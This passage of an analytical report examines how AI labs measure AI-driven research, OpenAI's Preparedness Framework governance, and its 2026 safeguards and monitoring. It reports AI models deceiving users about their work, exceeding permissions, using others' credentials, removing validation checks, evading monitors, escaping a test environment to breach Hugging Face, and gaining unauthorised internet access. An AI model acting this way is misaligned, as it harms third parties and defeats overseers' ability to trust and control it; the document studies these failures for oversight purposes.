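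The most systematic series is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

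Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

Anthropic based these ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It used its own models as raters. A model may misjudge how much of a task another copy of itself did, and the records may show who wrote the code more clearly than who had the idea. The index could also change if Anthropic switches rating models, even if the work stays the same. Anthropic acknowledges the problem of AI rating AI and the lack of a standard method. The jump from below 1% to 26% is still too large to dismiss as noise, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

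The index also measures the share of work that AI leads, not the speed of research. If 26% of the work took 26% of the time and Claude made that part instantaneous, research would go only about 1.35 times faster, with nothing else changed. The much larger share at AL3 may contribute more to the total speedup, but the index does not show how much time AI saves there.

Anthropic published figures on oversight with the index. At any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked more than 20,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged.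 At this scale, oversight of AI research already depends mostly on other AI systems. The low rate of blocked decisions is reassuring only if the monitors catch most of what they should, and the rate doesn't measure that.

The twofold test needs a different kind of evidence. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked at how quickly successive models had improved on a measure that combines many benchmarks. *Section 2* reports that the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on where the analysts placed the change. Most of that range is above two, but Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration, for four reasons:

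- It could confidently trace the gains to advances by human researchers.
- The measure looks backward, so it reflects the models that came before Mythos Preview.
- A roughly fourfold gain in staff productivity does not produce a fourfold gain in progress.
- Early claims of large gains due to AI did not hold up when the company investigated them.

The first reason would be the strongest if outsiders could check it, but they would need to know what each advance was and how the researchers arrived at it. It is also becoming harder to apply, since an advance made by humans may depend on hundreds of experiments that agents ran. The second reason is correct, but it also implies that the measure cannot be used to rule out an effect from the newest model.

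METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about model use. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

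METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it fully. The objection remained in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Both reviews cover Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they do not apply to Mythos Preview. The twofold test avoids the problem METR raised, because research can double in speed while people still do much of it.

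In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its internal research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low". A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company held this view with less conviction than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

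"Significantly faster" but less than twice as fast could mean 1.2 times or 1.9 times. The August report covered six months, roughly the period in which the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26%. If progress continues at a similar rate, Anthropic could pass the twofold mark between two reports. It may also have stronger models than the ones it sells, and these matter for this risk as soon as researchers can use them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model, an exploratory version that Anthropic did not intend to release.

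### OpenAI's research intern and the High threshold

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". It meant a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sam Altman had set the deadline in October 2025, along with a second goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI defined the goal, and its claim to have met it on time is based on its own measurement of its progress.

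It reports that, by mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

These figures measure how much work researchers give to agents. They do not show that the agents do the work of 3.1 people, since an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025. But its supply of computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase cannot be due to agents alone.

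Success rates on researchers' tasks are more relevant to the intern claim. OpenAI found that they generally rose between January and July. It used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may have favoured work that is easy to specify and check. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are also much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition.

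People still do most of the high-level planning. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, planning made up a minimal part, although every category had grown since January. The agents were especially good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Fewer people came to several teams' help sessions, and one team stopped holding them. This is modest but useful evidence that the agents removed a real delay.

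In the same post, OpenAI did not say whether these agents had reached its High threshold. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had rated that model below High for self-improvement. That rating would be much harder to defend for the agents it described in September.

The system arguably still falls below High. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI claims only that its system can handle well-defined tasks. A good engineer can also take a vague problem, decide what needs doing and notice when the plan is wrong. The frequent interventions suggest that the agents often cannot do this.

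The threshold concerns a model's impact, and many fast interns might have as much impact as one experienced engineer. Human assistants need direction too, so the fact that people intervene does not settle whether a model meets the threshold. The median researcher went from modest to daily use of agents in less than eight months. OpenAI says its findings fit a broad internal impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

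The evidence neither establishes nor rules out that the agents of September 2026 are High for self-improvement. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI treated models as High when it could not rule out that they were. The same approach here would mean treating these agents as High. This would add little burden for OpenAI, because it already requires the same security controls for any model it treats as High in biology or cybersecurity. The main benefit would be to give outsiders a reason to ask how far the company had got in preparing for Critical.

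OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and cannot assume that safety work will keep pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a separate post, describing the growing dangers and calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

### Outside tests of research agents

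Before Claude Mythos Preview was released, METR and Epoch AI tested it on a machine-learning problem with no published solution. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers saw a significant improvement in its usefulness for real research, but also poor judgement about which ideas were good, weak testing of hypotheses and overconfident conclusions. They had very little time, and a single problem with five insights allows only a rough comparison. The weaknesses still matter, because choosing what to work on is the part of research that OpenAI's staff have delegated least to AI.

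Public benchmarks are easier to repeat but quickly stop being informative. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is a much narrower skill than deciding which experiment to run, and Anthropic accepts that such tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

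Chan and colleagues therefore propose measuring the research process. One of their metrics is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than labour. This share should rise if AI were replacing researchers, though it would also rise if a company bought more chips. A company's accounts would be easier to audit than an AI model's ratings of its Slack messages, but the company would first have to give auditors access to them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has said it will give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data comparable to what its own employees have. Evaluators could then rate a sample of the same work without using Claude and compare their result with the 26% figure.

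## Who decides at OpenAI once the evidence is in

Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so someone has to decide what to do despite the uncertainty. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company.

### From test results to a launch decision

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model that scored above its indicative thresholds in biology. After reading the Capabilities Report, the advisory group can conclude that the model has crossed the High threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes the second conclusion as suited to models that scored below the indicative thresholds, so it would be hard to justify here.

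If the group finds that the model has High capability, staff next write a Safeguards Report. For each route to severe harm, they give evidence of how well the safeguards work, estimate the residual risk and note any important limitations in the evidence. For the biology model, one route might be a novice using a jailbreak to get past the model's refusals, and the evidence might be how often expert red-teamers succeed in doing so. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before the group has ruled on its capability. It also expects most releases to reuse safeguards from earlier ones.

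The group then considers the model's capability, the threat model, the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create. It again has three options:

- recommend deployment, if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk
- ask for more tests of the safeguards
- find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend better ones or a different kind of release

OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable residual risk, so the group has to decide what "sufficiently" means in each case. It may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable when two measures work equally well, but when the evidence is unclear, it could lead the group to favour an extra safeguard over a delay.

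The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides whether to go ahead and accepts any residual risk on the company's behalf. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision. If a danger develops quickly, OpenAI can ask for a fast-track review of the report by the advisory group, whose chair works with leadership on an immediate response. The framework sets no deadline for this.

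### Who appoints, pays and overrules

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the advisory group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so under the published rules the other members cannot outvote the chair. A member who opposes an important launch therefore depends on the person who wanted that launch to reappoint them.

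Leadership also decides how much money and staff the framework gets, which is a less visible form of influence than rejecting a recommendation. If the testing team is too small or has too little time, the group may receive a weak Capabilities Report and approve a release that better tests would have called into question.

OpenAI says leadership can decide without the group so that the group cannot "filibuster". This is a good reason for a rule, since a group that never reached a conclusion could otherwise delay a release or an urgent safety measure indefinitely. But the rule is much broader than this purpose requires. A deadline for the group, with leadership free to proceed if the group missed it, would have been enough.

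The board's power to reverse decisions is the strongest check in the framework, but directors can use it only on decisions they know about.

Employees have a weaker check. OpenAI keeps a record of the reports and the group's reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and compare what the group advised with what the company did. They can also report possible violations under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, and the company promises to investigate and to take corrective action on any violations it confirms.

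The framework allows the chief executive to reject the group's advice, so doing so is not in itself a violation. An employee who learned of a rejection and wanted to show a violation would have to argue that OpenAI had broken the rule against releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards. But leadership also makes the final decision inside the company on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

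### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The chief executive's final say and the rule against filibustering both date from the December 2023 beta. But under that version, the board and staff automatically received more information, and the Preparedness team had its own role.

| Matter | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting | The Preparedness team reports monthly to the advisory group, leadership and the board | Reports for each covered deployment go to the advisory group |
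| Fast-track review | The Preparedness team can request it | "We" can request it |
| Appointing the advisory group | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Information for the board | The board receives documents without having to ask | The board's committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
| Information for staff | Reports and decisions are visible inside the company, with redactions | Employees can request a summary |
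| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | A lower priority than continuous red teaming |

The 2025 framework gives the Preparedness team no role by name. The advisory group oversees the framework together with the leader of OpenAI's safety organisation, and the document does not specify which staff write the reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Without the team, OpenAI could still follow the 2025 procedure with any qualified staff, whereas it could not have followed the 2023 procedure as written.

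Losing the monthly report may matter more than losing the name. The team sent that report to the board whether or not a launch was pending, so directors could learn of a growing risk from the people who had measured it. A committee that has to require reports needs some idea of what to ask for. The practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests, because OpenAI had separately promised in 2024 that the committee would receive regular technical assessments and meet representatives of its safety and security teams.

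### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its safety committee on 28 May 2024, led by chief executive Sam Altman and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI forms safety committee and starts building next AI model*. Several senior employees joined them, including Aleksander Madry, then head of preparedness. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. Because Altman helped to lead it, the committee in this form could not give the board an independent view of his decisions.

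That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee of the board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman was no longer a member. Company leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

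OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. The committee had to remain part of the non-profit and keep its power to halt a release. Kolter could not sit on the for-profit company's board, though he could observe its meetings. On questions of safety and security, the for-profit company's directors had to consider only the company's mission, not investors' returns.

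These conditions make the committee's power more secure than the framework does, because OpenAI can rewrite its own framework but would have trouble quietly dropping a commitment it made to two state law officers. The conditions cannot ensure that the committee uses its power or hears about a problem in time. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta has yet to prove this, but if he is right, the people who brief the committee work in that culture.

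OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in the same month, describes the committee's current place. A model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee of the Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves unclear which determinations go to either body. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group reviews every covered deployment. The blog post does not replace that rule, but it also does not confirm that OpenAI still follows it in every case.

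### Does the framework guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed criticism of these arrangements in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible, and for whom. In their version, an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. People can work around a request but not a demand. The researchers sorted passages of the 2025 framework into these classes for three actors: OpenAI's leadership, the advisory group and the board's committee.

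Coggins and colleagues found that the framework makes many requests but no demands. It requests that OpenAI evaluate its Tracked Categories and that the advisory group recommend safeguards, but leadership can bypass the evaluations and reject the safeguards. It also requests that the board's committee hold leadership to account, but does not guarantee that the committee will. The researchers concluded that the framework guarantees no risk mitigation and allows the chief executive to deploy models with High or Critical capabilities.

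This is correct about the chief executive's formal powers, which are the strongest part of the argument. The general conclusion is less informative because the method cannot distinguish a strict voluntary policy from a lax one. One of the researchers' reasons for finding that the framework demands nothing is that it is materially only a PDF file. By that standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything, even one that gave the advisory group a veto.

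The researchers also give too little weight to the limits on one power they criticise. They write that the chief executive may deploy dangerous capabilities "especially if other developers do so". OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, but it must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. The weakness of these limits is that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the first two conditions.

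Their doubt about the board's committee rests partly on a mistake. They write that the chief executive "currently co-leads" it and cite the announcement of May 2024, but Altman had left the committee a year before their paper appeared. Their other reason is better. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back as chief executive within days. A board that has seen this may hesitate to confront him again, whatever its formal powers.

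OpenAI's defenders can answer that companies normally work this way: specialists advise, an executive decides, and the board can overrule or replace the executive. They can add that a single named decision-maker is easier to hold responsible for a bad decision than a committee whose members can blame each other. METR's comparison of safety policies gives this answer some support, since it lists internal and external oversight among the policies' common elements.

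Executives usually have the final say over risks that fall mainly on their own company and its customers, but a pathogen or a major cyberattack could kill people who never dealt with OpenAI and cannot hold its chief executive to account. Governments do not usually leave the decision to the manufacturer when a product could do this much damage, as with a new drug or an airliner. Common practice therefore justifies letting an executive decide within the company, but not the absence of anyone outside it who can refuse.

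OpenAI could reduce its chief executive's discretion without giving the advisory group a veto. For instance, it could require leadership to explain in writing to the board's committee, before a launch, why it had rejected the group's advice. The company could add this requirement as it rewrites the framework. It said in August 2026 that the rewrite was under way and that outside organisations would take part, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

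### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched on 3 September. The company had planned an October release in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. The new model was better at writing and at completing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report.

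Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done. It was also worse at staying within the limits of its permission. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily when it met an obstacle. The new model was less prone to giving up, which OpenAI calls laziness, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its limits (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

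Outsiders cannot tell how large the decline was. The Journal reported worse results in two safety evaluations without naming them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The public accounts also don't identify who made the decision. They attribute it to "the company" and quote Jain explaining it, which doesn't show that Jain made it. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or a delegate. The accounts don't mention a recommendation from the advisory group or a review by the board's committee, though both may have happened in private.

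OpenAI did not say that the model had crossed a new tracked threshold in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity, and held back Astra's successor for faults that have no threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

The thresholds may still have mattered indirectly. GPT-6.1 Astra was generally more capable than its predecessor, so it had probably also reached Critical in cybersecurity, although OpenAI published no rating. For a model that could cause severe harm by acting on its own, a Safeguards Report can rely on claims that the model follows instructions and shows minimal signs of deception. The faults Jain described would weaken both claims, so the advisory group could have found the safeguards insufficient under the existing framework, but nobody has reported that it did.

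The decision is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the chief executive's discretion, because OpenAI held back a model when no published threshold required it to. It did so a day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new products. But caution was also easier than usual. OpenAI had added two other GPT-6 models the week before and said that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and Altman had just endorsed a slower pace of development. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would hold back a model it badly needed to sell when it was under little scrutiny.

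The case also supports the critics' main point, since the same discretion would have allowed OpenAI to release the model. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for the safety and alignment of models it ships to users, but the public does not know what score a model needs to clear it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. If that framework included minimum results on deception and on staying within authorised limits, outsiders could check the next model against them.

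## Safeguards before release, during training and in internal use

Most of OpenAI's safeguards for a High model only have to be ready by the release date. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems. Over the following months, OpenAI applied much more of its safeguard work to training and internal use.

### Matching safeguards to routes

OpenAI's staff first list the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose existing safeguards or new ones to build. They then decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result it must reach, which OpenAI calls an efficacy threshold.

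Suppose the route to harm is a novice who uses a jailbreak to get help with a pathogen. The safeguard could be training the model to resist jailbreaks. Staff could measure how long skilled red-teamers need to find a jailbreak that works, and might require that it take at least 200 hours. That number is only an illustration, because the framework gives no such figures. OpenAI also describes its lists of safeguards as examples and says many of the techniques need further research.

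OpenAI considers two main ways a model could cause severe harm. A malicious user could exploit it, or a misaligned model could act on its own. OpenAI covers theft separately, in its security threat models. For a model with High capability, it must limit access to the staff who need it, have more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure, keep security staff on call around the clock and bring in outside auditors. The other safeguards depend on these security controls, because a thief could run a stolen copy without OpenAI's monitors or identity checks.

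### Safeguards against malicious users

OpenAI can argue that a model is safe from misuse because users cannot get the dangerous help (robustness), because monitors will catch them in time (usage monitoring), or because the people with access will not misuse it (trust-based access). It has to make at least one of these claims for every plausible known route to misuse.

Robustness usually means training the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI could also filter dangerous material out of the training data, make the model unlearn it, or adjust the model's internal activity while it runs. To test robustness, OpenAI can pay outsiders for successful jailbreaks, count the jailbreaks that occur in real use, and measure how much effort red-teamers need to find one.

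Usage monitoring is meant to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. Other AI models look for these requests and for jailbreak attempts, block what they can and pass the rest to people. OpenAI can test what share of harmful requests the monitors catch and what share of their alarms are correct. Even a good monitor's alarms can be mostly false. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, only about one alarm in 1,050 is correct. OpenAI therefore needs enough investigators to find the real cases before serious harm occurs. How quickly they have to work depends on the threat, since a hacker may need weeks of help, while a few good answers could be enough for someone building a weapon.

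With trust-based access, OpenAI limits who can use the capability. It can verify identities, stop banned users from opening new accounts, and release a model to a small group before a larger one. It can test these measures by having red-teamers try to create many accounts without being detected.

Combining safeguards usually reduces risk, but by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If refusals and monitors would each stop 90% of dangerous requests, and their failures are unrelated, 1% get through. But a request that looks like legitimate research may get past both. If every request that gets past the refusals also gets past the monitors, 10% get through.

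OpenAI needs more than refusals in cybersecurity because a company testing its own network and a criminal attacking someone else's may make the same request. A model that always refuses is useless to the defender. OpenAI therefore gave people different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra. Most users get the limited version, and Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's list of safety posts, *Safety*, also includes GPT-6 Cyber, a separate product the company announced on 5 November.

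This arrangement is sensible for a capability that defenders also need, but it has drawbacks. Defenders outside the trusted group get a weaker tool. A jailbreak of the public version becomes more valuable as the capability behind its refusals grows. Vetting users also does not prevent harm that a model causes on its own.

### Safeguards against a misaligned model

OpenAI's framework lists five possible claims for a misaligned model. An attacker who took control of a model could also make it dangerous in this way.

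| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the autonomy to cause the harm | It fails tests of long tasks without human direction | It completes such tasks |
| It has good values | Red-teamers and monitors find no significant harmful behaviour, even where the model has no instructions | It deceives people or schemes |
| It follows instructions | It does what users intend in large-scale, realistic use | It lies to users or tries to leave its container |
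| People and AI monitors can stop it | Monitors catch a high share of harmful actions by an agent that red-teamers have trained to misbehave | Monitors miss actions, or people respond too late |
| The system around it prevents the harm | It lacks the internet access, passwords or permissions it would need | It gets past simpler versions of the controls in "canary" tests |

OpenAI can no longer rely on its strongest models lacking autonomy, since Astra broke out of a browser's protections without expert guidance. It can also rely less on the surrounding system, because Astra defeated some software similar to what OpenAI uses to isolate its models. OpenAI therefore has to rely more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring.

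OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment*, a post of 3 December 2026, that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, so it combines fixed tests, observation of real use and searches for misbehaviour by AI agents. The fixed tests for GPT-6.2 cover failures such as bypassing restrictions and misleading users about obstacles, which are similar to the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

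In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what the tester wanted respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models, but they are less useful for predicting how often a model will misbehave.

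OpenAI also gives auditor agents a lot of computing power and lets them vary tasks until a model does something wrong. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This method can find rare faults that ordinary tests would miss, but it cannot measure how common those faults are, because the auditors seek out unusual conditions.

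OpenAI lists adherence to its Model Spec as one of the safeguards that could support the claim about instructions. The company revised the document on 29 October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

Monitoring is useful partly because it can work even if the model's values are bad. In October 2026, OpenAI described how it tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Such tests are better evidence that the monitors work than a month without alerts, which could mean either that nothing happened or that the monitors missed something.

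### No stated level of assurance

When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, it said the framework contained stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Staff must now set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. But OpenAI does not state how high those thresholds must be, how confident the Safety Advisory Group must be in the evidence, or how results for separate safeguards combine into a judgement about the whole risk.

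These gaps allow very different decisions. If a model creates a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack that would kill 5,000 people, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is half a death a year. Members of the advisory group could sincerely call either risk sufficiently small, and neither decision would clearly break the framework.

OpenAI could reasonably object to a single limit on total risk, because nobody knows the probability of an attack that has never happened and a required number would look more exact than the evidence behind it. But this is a poor reason not to publish the efficacy thresholds for individual safeguards, since OpenAI can measure how long a jailbreak takes to find or what share of harmful actions a monitor catches. It could withhold the few figures that might help an attacker.

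### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

The framework's marginal-risk clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

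The clause makes sense if attackers can easily switch to the other model, because OpenAI's stricter safeguards would then inconvenience legitimate users without preventing much harm. But to switch easily, attackers must know about the other model, have access to it and find it equally useful. OpenAI's model might be more capable or easier to use, in which case its safeguards would still prevent attacks.

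A bigger problem is that OpenAI could use the clause repeatedly. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could reduce its figure to 55% and remain more protective. If another company then released a model that stopped only 20%, OpenAI could reduce its figure again. It might judge each change too small to matter, although the total reduction would be large. OpenAI avoids this problem when it measures biological capability by comparing every model with the tools of 2021, but it has no such fixed baseline for safeguards.

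Open-weight models would make the requirement to stay "more protective" very easy to meet. Their developers cannot monitor people who run them on their own computers, and users can train the models to stop refusing requests. If open-weight models matched Astra's cyber skills in early 2027, as the lag AISI measured would suggest, almost any safeguard at OpenAI would count as more protective, and the decision would depend mainly on OpenAI's own estimate of the overall risk.

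OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, so outsiders should at least learn of it. Even without the clause, though, the advisory group considers other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The promise doesn't cover this, so the group can do it without a public announcement.

### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model involved because it had underestimated the model's capabilities, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted by The Next Web. Anthropic later found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. ITPro reports that California, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face incident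 was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

Pachocki's explanation shows a weakness in OpenAI's approach of choosing safeguards according to how capable it thinks a model is. If OpenAI underestimates a model, it may leave out the safeguards that would have limited the damage. Staff can reduce this risk by applying some safeguards to every frontier model before they know the test results.

OpenAI announced its response on 18 August, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It had imposed a two-week pause on deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A significant share of its research on Astra and on cybersecurity also remained on hold until it could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

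Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI also planned to introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development and to spend more computing power on understanding how its models reason. The company said it was making these changes as part of a broader tightening of its standards and in response to the breach. It announced at the same time that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

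The change that required the most computing power was in monitoring. OpenAI began using classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This takes about 20% more computing power, so with a fixed supply of chips, a training run would take about 20% longer, or OpenAI would get about 17% less training done in the same time. The Next Web reports that OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, the monitoring has also applied to every use of Astra with tools.

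The 20% figure is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to slow its research for safety, but it doesn't measure how much protection the monitoring provides. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how much dangerous behaviour the classifiers miss.

### Did OpenAI follow its rule for Critical models?

OpenAI's 2025 rule required the company to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified Critical safeguards. The rule was stricter than the 2023 beta in one respect, because it made no exception for work to make the model safer. The safeguards had to protect against both the model itself and malicious people inside or outside the company.

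| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Announced the training pause and the rewrite of the framework |
| 28 August | Ended the hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | Said that Astra met the Critical threshold, and described safeguards for Critical capabilities |
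| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it did not. When the company rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had not firmly promised the update, but it had relied on that expectation when it left the Critical safeguards undefined.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed the rule to halt. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, which implies that other Astra work could continue. OpenAI could argue that these requirements were the missing Critical standard, so it had specified the safeguards by 7 August and no longer needed a full halt.

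That reading is possible but generous. The framework requires both safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI did not publicly describe its safeguards for Critical capabilities until 1 September. Before then, outsiders could not tell whether it had a complete standard or a set of emergency measures. Also, "halt further development" plainly means stopping all such work, and OpenAI stopped only part of it.

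OpenAI greatly reduced the share of chips it gave to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, although most of the freed chips went to other models. The August measures seriously slowed work on this one group of models but fell short of the halt that the published rule describes.

The rule may have been too blunt, because a complete halt would also stop the tests and alignment work that OpenAI needs to make a Critical model safe. A better rule would list the work that can continue and the security that work requires, and prohibit everything else. OpenAI arrived at something like this in August, but only after it already had the model.

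### The September stop

OpenAI had another failure soon after, on 20 September 2026, when a research model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenAI's account.

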